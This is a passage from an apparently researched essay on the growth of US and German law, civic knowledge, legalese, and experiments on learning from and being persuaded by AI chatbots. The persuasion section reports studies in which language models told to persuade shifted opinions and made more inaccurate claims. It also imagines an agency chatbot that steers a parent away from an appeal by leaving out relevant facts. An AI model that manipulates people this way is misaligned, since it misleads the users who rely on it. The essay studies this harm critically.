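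|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.0 million | 21.2 million | +51% | 4.5 million | 7.4 million | +64% |
| Structural elements | 452,400 | 828,100 | +83% | 120,600 | 161,400 | +34% |
| Cross-references | 58,000 | 88,600 | +53% | 76,900 | 139,100 | +81% |

American drafters mostly split the law into more pieces, while German drafters mostly added references between the pieces. Katz and colleagues think both changes tend to make the law harder to use, because readers more often have to piece a rule together from several places.

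One of their samples, from American housing law, includes a rule for checking whether a low-income housing project exceeds a federal cost limit. An official compares the project's rents with 120 per cent of the local market rental, multiplied by the number of homes. The section containing this rule relies on a second section for the appraisal, a third for the project's rents, and a fourth, in a different part of the code, for the market rental. A tenant could therefore understand every word of the first section and still be unable to do the calculation.

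Katz and colleagues also sorted the law into subjects using its cross-references, assuming that laws that cite each other heavily belong together. In both countries, the groups on social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest, and tax law grew strongly too. Much of the growth was therefore in the kind of law that determines whether a parent like Ines gets help with her nursery bill.

*Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) covers regulations as well as statutes. Regulations are the rules that government departments issue under powers the legislature gives them. American federal regulations almost doubled between 1998 and 2019, from 43.9 million words to 84.3 million, and the number of references among them rose by 159 per cent. Regulations accounted for most of the growth in American federal law. German regulations grew by 39 per cent over the same period,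 more slowly than German statutes.

### Why length is an imperfect measure

How much German law has grown depends partly on what one counts. Germany had about 1,550 federal acts in 1994 and only about 1,600 in 2018, but the acts contained 64 per cent more words. The number of acts had risen to over 1,800 by 2005, and the government then deliberately cut it back to about 1,550 by 2011. The cuts briefly affected the other measures too. Germany passed eight statutes to clear out old law in 2006, and Coupette and colleagues found that every German figure they tracked fell that year, for the only time in the period.

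A longer law can also be easier to understand. Suppose the childcare statute says that a parent loses the benefit if she changes nurseries "without good cause". Ines would have to guess whether the closure of her first nursery counted. If the legislature replaced that phrase with a list of twelve good causes, the statute would be a page longer, but she could look up the answer.

Cross-references are a somewhat better guide because they show how much a reader has to move between sections, but even they exaggerate the problem. Coupette and colleagues found that most sections receive few references or none, while a small number receive hundreds, and that this gap widened as the law grew. A reader who knows the few heavily cited sections can follow a lot of new law. The researchers conclude that the law has become harder to navigate more slowly than the number of references has grown. On the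 other hand, their software detected only references to particular sections in standard wording, so it missed references to whole chapters or to acts by their popular names.

The Information Law Institute's *Law and Complexity* uses "complex system" to mean one with many components that interact, sometimes with surprising results such as feedback and tipping points. Word counts don't measure these interactions. A two-line rule that reduces a parent's housing allowance whenever her childcare benefit goes up could cause her more trouble than a hundred new pages on shipping. The counts also leave out court decisions, state law, agencies' guidance to their staff, the terms of online platforms, and software such as the score that stopped Ines's payments. Most of these have probably grown too, so the counts are more likely to understate the growth of governing systems than to overstate it. There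 is strong evidence that federal law in these two countries has become more complex, though nobody can say exactly by how much.

### What Americans know about politics

The longest comparisons of what people know are about American politics. *Stability and Change in the U.S. Public's Knowledge of Politics* (Delli Carpini and Keeter, 1991) compares answers to fourteen questions that the polling company Gallup asked between 1945 and 1957 with the answers 610 adults gave to the same questions by telephone in 1989. The share of correct answers rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on eight questions, barely moved on three, and fell by 5, 9 and 10 points on the other three.

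Americans did slightly better overall in 1989, but knowledge appeared to have declined once Delli Carpini and Keeter took education into account. A high school graduate in 1989 seemed to know less than one had a generation or two earlier. The overall results could still improve because Americans had far more schooling in 1989 than in the 1940s, and people with more schooling usually do better on such questions.

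A change in who finished school could explain this result, though pessimists could reasonably cite it. When few people finished high school, those who did were often from better-off families or keener on study. As more people stayed on, the average graduate became more ordinary, which would lower the score at each level of schooling even if nobody knew less than a similar person had known before. The unadjusted figures are the relevant ones for judging whether the public as a whole understands less. In their later book, *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), Delli Carpini and Keeter concluded that citizens seemed about as informed as they had been half a century earlier. In 1945, 43 per cent of Americans could name neither of their senators, compared with 45 per cent in 1989.

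Cable news and the internet then made political information much easier to get, but Americans' political knowledge changed little. Pew Research Center's *Public Knowledge of Current Affairs Little Changed by News and Information Revolutions* (2007) compared a new survey of 1,502 adults with surveys from the late 1980s. In 1989, 74 per cent could name the vice president, Dan Quayle. In 2007, 69 per cent could name Dick Cheney, according to NewsWatch's *More news hasn't made Americans more news-aware, finds study* (2007), and the share who could name their state's governor had fallen from 74 to 66 per cent. These declines are small, and names are a noisy measure because some politicians are in the news more than others. Still, the result is evidence against expecting people to learn about institutions just because the information is easy to find.

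The most recent figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which surveys Americans about their constitution every year. *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of 1,034 adults could name all three branches in August 2026. The figure was 70 per cent in 2025 and 65 per cent in 2024, and the latest drop is not statistically significant. Asked which rights the First Amendment protects, 73 per cent named freedom of speech, down from 79 per cent a year earlier but about the same as in 2024. Only 12 per cent named the right to petition the government, which Ines would be using if she were an American complaining to her representative about the agency.

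In an older Annenberg poll, reported by The College Fix, only about a quarter of people could name all three branches of government, down from 38 per cent in 2013. By 2023 the figure was 66 per cent, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Don't Know Key Facts About U.S. Constitution, Annenberg Civics Study Finds* (2023). It is unlikely that so many adults learned the branches in so few years. Annenberg moved the survey to the internet in 2023, and people answering on a screen have more time to think and can look things up. Results since the move are comparable with one another, and they are flat.

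The wording of a question can matter as much as how it is delivered. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Constitution Day Survey 2025* (2025), interviewers first asked people whether they happened to know any of the three branches of government, and then asked them to name some. A hesitant person could say no without trying to name any. They might well have recognised the right answer in a list. Pew ran a separate survey in 2007 to test multiple-choice versions of its own main questions.

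A poll that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, commissioned in June 2026 has a different wording problem. According to NextShark's *Nearly half of Americans don't know what the nation's 250th anniversary commemorates* (2026), 58 per cent of 2,253 adults failed to identify the Constitution's main purpose as establishing and limiting the federal government's powers. Someone who thinks its main purpose is to protect people's rights would count as wrong, although that view is defensible. A clearer gap in knowledge is that 55 per cent did not know the Supreme Court has the final say on whether a president's actions are constitutional.

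The youngest adults did worst in the Cato poll. In KIOS's *Nearly half of Americans surveyed don't know what America 250 commemorates* (2026), the historian Jack Rakove blames fragmented media and schools that put science and technology ahead of civics. He may be right about schools, but a single poll can't show a decline. Young people may always have known less and caught up as they began to pay taxes and vote.

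All these quizzes are American. Germany's federal statutes grew faster than America's, and American answers can't show whether Germans kept up with them.

### Taxes and benefits

Naming a senator and working out a tax bill take different knowledge. People might understand the rules about their own money much better than national politics, because mistakes cost them money. Or they might understand those rules worse, since tax and welfare law have grown so much.

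National quizzes can't settle whether understanding has fallen, because they ask everyone the same questions. If a researcher asks parents what they would lose by working one more day a week, the right answer differs between households. To mark the answers, the researcher needs each family's hours, income and nursery fees, and that year's rules. Repeating the test twenty years later is harder still, because the rules will have changed. The researcher would have to compare how often people were right and how large their errors were, rather than whether they still knew the same fact. A long series of such results would test the pessimistic argument far better than counting how many people can name the vice president.

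Without it, the quizzes support only the claim that Americans' knowledge of basic political facts has stayed low and fairly steady for about eighty years. They don't show whether a parent in 1950 could predict her tax bill better than a parent can now.

### Why legal texts are hard to read

Experiments on legal language use texts closer to the documents that affect people's own lives. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) asked whether ordinary readers struggle with contracts because the law uses concepts that take years of training to learn or because lawyers write badly.

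The researchers compared about 3.5 million words of contracts, including mortgage documents and terms of service, with other kinds of writing such as newspaper articles, film scripts and academic papers, as MIT News describes. The contracts contained far more rare jargon, passive verbs and unusual capital letters. They also contained many more *centre-embedded clauses*, in which the writer interrupts one clause to insert another. A childcare rule in this style might read:

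If a child moves from a nursery that the agency has approved under section 12 to another nursery, the parent must tell the agency within one month.

A reader has to hold "a parent whose child" in mind through two interruptions before finding out what the child does, and wait even longer to find out what the parent must do. The same rule could read:

> The agency approves nurseries under section 12. If your child leaves an approved nursery for another one, tell the agency within one month.

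The second version imposes the same duty, with the same deadline, on the same people.

The same researchers tested 108 people of different reading levels and found that even experienced readers remembered and understood less of contract passages with these features than of passages without them. Centre-embedded clauses reduced recall more than the other features did. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from strain on memory rather than from unfamiliar legal ideas.

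Lawyers don't seem to like this style either, which suggests that they don't need it to be precise. In a study published the following year, they "overwhelmingly always wanted plain English", Gibson told MIT. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* attributes the survival of legalese mainly to convenience and tradition, since copying old templates saves lawyers time and seems less risky.

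Copying is probably not the only cause. Martínez and colleagues later compared a much larger collection of texts and found that laws, like contracts, contain far more complex sentences than ordinary English does. The Living Library's *Even laypeople use legalese* summarises their experiments with 286 people, who wrote in a more convoluted way when asked to write an official law. Under what the researchers call the magic spell hypothesis, people expect a law to sound special, as they expect a spell to, because its words are supposed to do something.

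So some of the difficulty of the law could be removed without removing any of its rules. This matters because pessimists tend to treat hard-to-read law as an unavoidable result of a government that does a great deal. But efforts to simplify the language have achieved little so far, including President Nixon's call in the 1970s for federal regulations in "layman's terms" and the Plain Writing Act that Congress passed in 2010.

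Cost is one obstacle. The University of Texas' *Readable Contracts, part 2* asks who would pay to rewrite contracts when perhaps 9 per cent at most lead to a dispute and fewer than one in a thousand reach a court. This is a fair point about a contract between two companies with lawyers, but a much weaker one about a benefit regulation, which the government would rewrite once and hundreds of thousands of parents might need to read.

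Clearer writing would also solve only part of the problem. The experiments tested whether people could remember and understand a passage, not whether they could predict how an institution would treat them. A tenant who read a clear version of the housing rule would still need the other three sections. Ines wouldn't learn about the score from clearer childcare regulations, because it isn't in them. The experiments also don't show that legal writing has become worse, so bad drafting helps explain why people understand little of the law, but not why they would understand less than before.

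### The amount people understand and the share

The evidence doesn't support the strong version of the pessimists' historical claim, which is that people today understand less than earlier generations did. Americans' political knowledge was poor in the 1940s and is poor now, and nobody has a comparable record of what people knew about taxes or benefits.

The weaker version, which is all that the argument from specialisation needs, is that people understand a smaller share of what governs them:

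share understood = amount understood ÷ total amount there is to understand

US federal statutes and regulations together grew from 59.1 million words in 1998 to 105.7 million in 2019. If an American understood the same number of those words in both years, the share she understood fell by about 44 per cent. To keep that share constant, she would have had to understand nearly 80 per cent more law in 2019 than in 1998. The survey evidence gives no reason to think that people did so.

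These numbers are only an illustration, because words are a poor unit and most of the law will never affect a nurse in Ohio. Shipping, for example, was one of the subjects that grew fastest in the US Code relative to its size, and she doesn't need to understand it. A better denominator would be the rules that could change her income, home or rights. Nobody has counted those for ordinary households, but since welfare and tax law drove much of the growth, the share she understands has probably fallen on that measure too. So I think the weaker claim is likely true.

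It doesn't show whether people can find things out. The German justice ministry puts nearly all current federal law online for free, and Americans can download the whole US Code. In 1994 most people would have had to go to a library. Understanding in principle has almost certainly increased for published law. But there are gaps. Katz and colleagues had to sign a non-disclosure agreement with a private data provider to get a full set of older German laws, and Ines might need one of those older versions if she were disputing a payment from several years ago.

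Collective understanding is harder to judge. As the law grew, societies may have trained enough tax advisers, welfare lawyers and caseworkers to cover the new parts, so that the public as a whole understands as much of the system as it ever did. Or they may have fallen behind, especially where claimants can't afford advice. The answer depends on whether the people a rule affects have access to someone who understands it, which a count of lawyers wouldn't measure.

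A benefits agency could collect some of the missing evidence fairly cheaply. Each year it could ask a sample of parents, caseworkers and independent advisers to predict its decisions on some anonymous files, and record how often each group was right. If it started before it handed more of the work to AI, it would have a baseline for judging whether AI had reduced people's understanding of the benefits system.

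## Do people learn how institutions work by asking AI?

People already ask chatbots about politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 UK adults taken in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32 per cent had asked about politics or current affairs in the run-up to the vote, or about 13 per cent of eligible voters. Most of those who asked found the answers useful, and 87 per cent judged them accurate.

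A user's good opinion of an answer is weak evidence that she learned from it, so researchers have also run experiments. The main ones test whether people believe more true statements, answer questions about a proposed law correctly, feel that they understand a policy, or can give somebody else good advice. The results for AI are good on some of these tests and poor on others. None of these experiments measures whether people can predict an institution's decisions, which would be the best test of understanding.

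### Chatbots and search engines

Luettgau and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, followed their survey with a trial of 1,147 people. Participants used a 7-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated all the statements again.

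Looking a topic up made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less. In the researchers' statistical model, it widened the gap between the two by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that effect by only 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The pattern was the same for all three chatbots. People finished in about 18 minutes on average with a chatbot and about 20 with a search engine.

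"As effectively" is a fair summary of this result, but the interval is fairly wide. It is consistent with the chatbot having an advantage half as large as the benefit of doing the research at all, or a smaller disadvantage. The bigger limitation is that the trial tested beliefs about facts, which can become more accurate without people understanding more.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found much the same in the United States. In two nationally representative survey experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, they randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from Google users in either respect. However, engaging directly with ChatGPT improved people's comprehension of the material they had looked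 up, compared with using Google. There is therefore little sign that chatbots leave people worse informed than search does, and a hint that they may sometimes help more.

### A chatbot for California's ballot measures

A ballot measure, unlike a crime rate, is a proposed rule with conditions, exceptions and effects on other rules. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested whether a chatbot helps people understand such measures. Californians vote directly on some laws, and before the November 2024 election the state gave them a 144-page official guide. The researchers built a chatbot on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had it draw its answers from the guide.

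In October 2024, researchers recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each voter one of three ballot measures: raising the minimum wage, letting cities expand rent control, or increasing penalties for some drug and theft crimes. They answered five multiple-choice questions and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Half the voters could consult a chatbot as they answered, and the other half could consult an online guide.

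Two questions were basic, with answers on the first page or two of the guide. On these, the chatbot made no difference to accuracy, and people using it took about five seconds longer. The other three required further reading, for example to find out what share of Californians already live under local rent control. People with the guide got 76 per cent of these right, while people with the chatbot got about 89 per cent right and were about seven seconds faster per question.

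The chatbot group was also less often sure of a wrong answer. On the in-depth questions, Ash and colleagues' measure of this overconfidence fell from 25 to 11 per cent. They conclude that the chatbot helped people judge their own performance. But average confidence hardly changed, so the drop could be mostly because people made half as many mistakes, which gave them half as many chances to be confidently wrong.

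The quiz was also open-book, and many participants pasted its questions into the chatbot. These questions made up about 35 per cent of the messages they sent. A high score therefore partly shows that the chatbot could find the right paragraph. About a week later, 1,169 of the participants took a similar quiz without the chatbot or the guide. The guide group got 66 per cent right, and the chatbot group did no better. The chatbot group also didn't write better explanations of how they intended to vote, according to a language model that scored the reasoning out of ten.

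Some people had gone back to their chatbot or guide during that week. Those who returned to the chatbot scored 9 points higher on the quiz than chatbot users who hadn't, but didn't give clearly better reasons for their vote. Those who returned to the guide gave better reasons, by 0.8 of a point out of ten, but didn't score higher on the quiz. This fits the idea that a chatbot helps people learn answers, while a document helps them understand how the answers are connected. But the results justify little more than another experiment, because people chose whether to return, and those who went back to the chatbot were older and much less likely to be Republicans than those who didn't.

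There was some evidence that the chatbot made people more curious. At the end of the survey, about 12 per cent of chatbot users opened the material on another ballot measure, compared with 7 per cent of guide users. Chatbot users also spent 20 seconds longer looking into a question of their own, which Ash and colleagues count as engagement. But they were no more likely to find an answer, so they may just have spent the extra time typing and waiting.

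Forgetting may not matter much if Ines can ask the chatbot again, but she has to know when to ask. A parent who forgets that changing nurseries can trigger a review will sign a new contract without looking up the details, and ask the chatbot only after the money stops.

### Better letters, but no better understanding

Before a US federal agency issues a regulation, it normally publishes a draft and invites public comments. In practice, organisations with money and specialised knowledge have most of the influence. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, examined whether language models could open this process to more people. Participants wrote mock comments on a policy proposal, some with an AI model's help and some without.

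People with AI found the comments easier to write, whatever their level of education. But they didn't report understanding the policy any better. Arsenault and Kreps add that education remained the strongest predictor of understanding.

It is slightly surprising that people didn't even feel they understood the subject better. People tend to overrate their understanding of policies, so an easier task might well have left them feeling that they had mastered the subject.

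In another test, reviewers rated comments written with AI as higher quality. People with less education gained about as much as people with more, so AI didn't narrow the gap between them. Arsenault and Kreps suggest that the improvement may still matter more to people with less education, because officials probably don't take a comment seriously unless it meets some minimum standard. If officials set aside anything they would rate below five out of ten, for example, going from four to six would get a comment read, while going from seven to nine would change little. That is plausible, but the reviewers only rated the comments, and a real agency might respond differently.

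The same help could give Ines a well-argued appeal that she would struggle to defend if a judge questioned her about it. Many claimants would be happy with that, and rightly so if the appeal succeeds on the written argument alone.

### Summaries and links

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports the least favourable results for AI. In seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants in total, people learned about a topic from either an AI model's summary or ordinary web search links. Those who used the summary ended up with shallower knowledge, even when the summary and the links contained the same core facts.

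Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* describes how researchers measured shallowness. Their evidence included participants' reports of their own learning, the opinions of human judges, and software analysis of what participants wrote. The judges' opinions are the most convincing evidence. In one experiment, 1,501 people read advice that participants had written after their research, without knowing which tool the writer had used. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), they found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

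Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who follow links learn by finding, comparing and combining sources, which a summary does for them. If so, adding links to the summary shouldn't help much unless people open and read them. Melumad and Yun found that knowledge was still shallower when the summary came with live web links. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) had already reported that students' inquiries took less mental effort with a language model than with a search engine but had less depth.

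In an article for ScienceAlert, Melumad considers chatbots well suited to quick facts and less suited to building deep knowledge, but she doesn't conclude that people should avoid them. Participants had little reason to try hard. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that they were paid the same however good their advice was, and that people with a personal stake in a topic might behave differently. Ines has a stake, so she might read a summary twice and check the regulation behind it, but she might also have only ten minutes to get an answer before she collects the children.

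### How these results can all be true

The experiments would contradict each other if they had all measured the same thing, but they didn't.

| Study | What AI users were compared with | What the researchers measured | How AI users did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Search engine | Belief in true and false statements | About the same |
| Taylor and Richey | Google, or no help | Learning about crime rates and vaccine safety | Better than no help, mostly level with Google |
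| Ash and colleagues | Official voter guide | Answers about a ballot measure | Better with the chatbot open, level a week later without it |
| Arsenault and Kreps | No help | Quality of a comment and self-rated understanding | Better comments, no more understanding |
| Melumad and Yun | Web links | Depth of knowledge | Worse |

People can pick up as many facts from a chatbot as from a search engine and still know less about how those facts fit together, which is most of what there is to understand about an institution. Melumad and Yun kept the core facts equal in some of their comparisons and still found a difference in depth, so their result is compatible with that of Luettgau and colleagues.

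How much people learn by asking AI also depends on what they would use instead. Someone who would otherwise have no help learns more from almost any decent source. For someone who would otherwise read a long official guide, a chatbot quickly finds the right page, and she loses little practice in comparing sources because the guide is a single document. A web search leaves much more of the comparing to the reader, which makes it slower, but people may also learn more from it.

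Effort seems to connect many of these findings, and *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) examined it directly, using 397 conversations between 152 people and a chatbot about political issues in the United States and India, such as crime, air quality and unemployment. The chatbot ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and was instructed to behave like a tutor. It took people through news articles and competing interpretations but didn't give them the final answers to the survey questions.

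People learned more when the chatbot devoted more of its replies to explaining, but only to the extent that they did more thinking themselves. Furniturewala and colleagues inferred this thinking by counting words in people's messages that express causes, doubts or distinctions. Confidence, however, was higher with more explanation even after the researchers accounted for how much insight people's messages showed. Longer conversations mainly helped reflective users who already felt able to understand politics.

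Word counts are a crude measure of thought, and the study had no group that learned without the chatbot. Curiosity may also explain why people who wrote more thoughtful messages learned more. Still, if people need to think to gain knowledge from an explanation but not to gain confidence, a chatbot that explains everything very well could make a passive reader more confident without teaching her anything.

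There is some direct evidence that people who use AI can feel better informed than they are. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* describes a survey experiment in which 922 people in the United States and India used different tools to find political news. People who used GPT-4o reported learning more, but they were worse at recognising misinformation, especially when they used it as a chatbot. Women and others who didn't identify as men reported larger gains in knowledge, but their accuracy fell more.

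This seems to conflict with the British trial, where chatbots reduced belief in false statements as much as search did. Source quality may explain the difference. An audit in the same project found that GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News, whereas BallotBot's users got answers from a single official document. BallotBot shows what a chatbot can do when someone has chosen a reliable source for it, but it doesn't show that chatbots in general help voters.

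In all these tests, the researchers also told people what to find out, which made that part of the task easier than it is in life. BallotBot's users could paste in a good question, but Ines has to think of one herself. *LexPilot* (2026) includes a small pilot study of this problem, with eight law students and eight students who had no legal training. They read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, asking whether the plaintiff would win. The two groups' messages were similar in length, but the law students included 87 per cent of the details that experts considered important to the dispute, while the others included 68 per cent.

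A sample of sixteen students is too small to establish the size of this gap, though few lawyers would be surprised that it exists. Ines could easily describe her hours and income in detail but leave out the second change of nursery, because she hasn't been told that it matters. The answer she got would be correct for the facts she gave, but not for her family's actual situation. A chatbot could reduce the problem by prompting her for the missing details first, but it would need information about what the agency looks at, and the agency keeps its score secret.

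### When the chatbot has a side

Researchers told the chatbot to win people over in only one of these experiments, a further trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which 1,711 people did their research with GPT-4o. Some used a version instructed to argue for one side, and others used a version instructed to support whatever they already believed. Neither group ended up with less accurate beliefs than people who used the ordinary version.

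That is reassuring, but a much larger study points the other way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group had no such conversation.

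On average, the models moved people's opinions by 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in terms of people's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, never added more than a point.

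So a chatbot instructed to change someone's mind looks very much like one meant to inform her. They differ partly in accuracy. Across all the conversations, an AI rater judged 81 per cent of checkable claims accurate, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

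Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained between five and six claims, 16.0 per cent of them inaccurate. Someone who talked to the most persuasive version would therefore hear about fifteen true claims and six or seven false ones, instead of about five true and one false.

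The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it produced more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of including as many claims as possible. If so, developers might be able to make persuasive models more accurate without making them much less persuasive, and accuracy would then be a poor sign of whether a chatbot is neutral.

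The two studies can both be right because they measured different outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the side the model argued for. Luettgau and colleagues mostly measured whether people believed true statements more than false ones. Their persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so its effects towards and away from the truth may have cancelled out. A conversation can therefore make a person's beliefs more accurate and also move her towards an opinion that somebody else chose.

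This can happen even without false claims or any attempt to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which AI summaries of historical events shifted readers' political opinions, even though the summaries were accurate and answered neutral questions. Suppose Ines's agency offers its own chatbot, which tells her, accurately, that most appeals fail and that they take five months. If it leaves out that parents usually win when a nursery has closed, she will probably not appeal, and a fact-checker would find no errors in the conversation.

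*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning gave some protection to participants who saw it before a model tried to change their views. But Ines can't learn from a general warning which facts the agency's chatbot has left out.

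### Short sessions and older models

The learning experiments were short. Participants in the British trial spent less than twenty minutes on their research, and BallotBot's follow-up came about a week later. The models were mostly from 2024, and several had no access to the web. Newer models make fewer factual errors, so tests of the facts people learn would probably show better results for AI now. Melumad and Yun's result is less likely to go out of date, because it depends on how much work a summary leaves for the reader, and better summaries might leave even less.

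The comparison with search engines is also getting harder to interpret. Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines now show AI summaries, so a person who uses one may be reading much the same kind of text as a chatbot user.

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment on correcting false information with about 4,300 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants received links, a fixed explanation, a conversation with a chatbot, or nothing, and took another test without help roughly a week later. Engaging with the chatbot did not reliably teach people a skill they could use afterwards. This result is consistent with the BallotBot follow-up and comes from a larger, multi-country sample.

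The experiment in *AI-Voyager* (2026) uses a better test of understanding. People read about a bill with the help of either a general chatbot or one that could take on several perspectives. They then had to explain aloud what the bill was about, name two of its important provisions, and say who might be affected and how. The last question tests understanding much better than multiple choice does, because a good answer has to connect a rule to its consequences.

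Nobody yet knows the long-term effects of asking AI, and *The calculator analogy* notes that there are no longitudinal studies of them. It also cites four large reviews of AI in education from 2025, which found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge, though one found smaller and more fragile effects on students' autonomy. Unlike a parent asking AI about a letter from an agency, students have teachers who set the tasks and decide when to take the tool away.

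Companies' records of what millions of people ask their chatbots cover much longer periods than any experiment. But *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that such records can't by themselves show what caused a change in people's behaviour. If people who ask a chatbot about benefits come to know more about them, they may have learned it from dealing with the agency every month, which may also be why they started asking.

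*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics makes up a minority of recorded conversations with AI, and that in most of the political ones people are trying to get something done rather than express a view. Someone who asks a chatbot to write to the benefits agency, for example, will often send the letter without asking how the agency makes its decisions. The experiments, by contrast, mostly paid people to find things out. Ordinary use may therefore teach people less about institutions than the experiments suggest, even when the chatbot could have explained everything they needed to know.

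## Will AI make rules simpler or more complex?

BallotBot's users asked about existing ballot measures. The people who write them can use AI too, and how they use it will affect how much everyone else has to understand.

AI makes rules easier to read, but also easier to write and apply. As long as caseworkers calculate childcare benefits by hand, the legislature will probably use only a few income bands, because a more elaborate scheme would cost too much to run. Software could apply a different rate for every nursery, weekday and age of child at almost no extra cost. Few parents could then predict their payments, even though the rules would be far less complex than the law written for machines that Kulveit and colleagues imagine. But AI could also find provisions that no longer have any effect, so that the legislature can repeal them. Whether rules become simpler or more complex therefore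 depends mostly on whether rule-makers gain more from detail or from simplicity.

### Why legislators may write longer laws

*AI Will Write Complex Laws*, a January 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, argues that American legislators already want more detail in laws than their staff can easily write. One reason is that when one party controls Congress and the other holds the White House, Congress distrusts the executive and wants to leave its agencies as little discretion as possible. A study cited in the essay found that significant laws enacted between 1993 and 2014 were 65 per cent more complex under divided government than similar laws under unified government. Divided government has also become more common, rising from 7 of the 34 Congresses between 1900 and 1970 to 20 of the 28 since.

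Gridlock adds to the demand for detailed laws, because Congress passes so few that legislators and lobbyists treat each bill as a rare opportunity and load it with provisions. In June 2024, the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, which had given agencies broad power to fill in what a statute left open. Congress now has more reason to write the details itself, or to say explicitly that an agency may decide them.

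AI can supply the detail that complex laws require. A legislator's staff know a few subjects well, while a language model can draft passages on subjects as different as crop-harvesting machinery and street lighting, and keep track of thousands of pages. Schneier and Sanders compare adding one AI tool to hiring several more staff, but at a much lower cost. No one has to approve the use of AI for drafting. In 2023, legislators in a Brazilian municipality passed a bill without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

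This could shift power from the executive to the legislature. If a statute requires the state to cover "reasonable" nursery fees, the agency decides what is reasonable, but if the statute lists a ceiling for every region and age group, the agency only applies the list. A legislature that used to leave such decisions to officials because it lacked the staff could start making them itself.

The shift isn't certain, because Congress often benefits from vague laws. As Schneier and Sanders concede, vagueness lets legislators leave hard choices to officials, and AI doesn't remove that incentive. Agencies can also use AI to write regulations, which already accounted for most of the recent growth in American federal law. The study behind the 65 per cent figure measured how exactly a law divides power among agencies and officials, not how hard the law is to follow. Some detail, such as a list of good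 causes for changing nurseries, makes a law easier to follow.

Schneier and Sanders also expect AI to make laws clearer. An AI reviewer could notice that an insurance bill leaves a disaster out of one list but includes it in all the others. In 2015 a four-word drafting error nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act, putting health care for more than 7 million Americans at risk. But a tool that catches errors in long bills also makes long bills safer to pass, so it could encourage legislators to write more of them.

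### Cheaper rules and cheaper reading

A simple invented model shows how these effects compete. Suppose a rule-maker starts with the most useful rules and keeps adding more, so that the nth rule brings a benefit of 100/n. Each rule costs c to write and apply. The rule-maker stops when the next rule would no longer be worth its cost:

100/n = c, so n = 100/c

At a cost of 1 there are 100 rules. If AI cuts the cost to 0.25, there are 400. A citizen who can follow 50 rules used to follow half of them and now follows an eighth, even though she knows as much as before. If AI also helps her read, her share can recover:

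| Cost per rule | Number of rules | Rules she can follow | Share she follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 50 | 1/8 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 200 (four times as many) | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 300 (six times as many) | 3/4 |

Suppose a person can follow half of the rules that apply to her. If making a rule then takes 1/k as much work, the number of rules grows k-fold, and she can follow r times as many as before, her share becomes ½ × r/k. It rises only if r is larger than k, so the number of rules she can follow has to grow by a larger factor than the work of making them falls.

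That exact condition depends on the formula for benefits. If the value of extra rules falls faster, say as 10,000/n², the same drop in cost only doubles the number of rules, from 100 to 200, and she would need to follow twice as many to keep her share.

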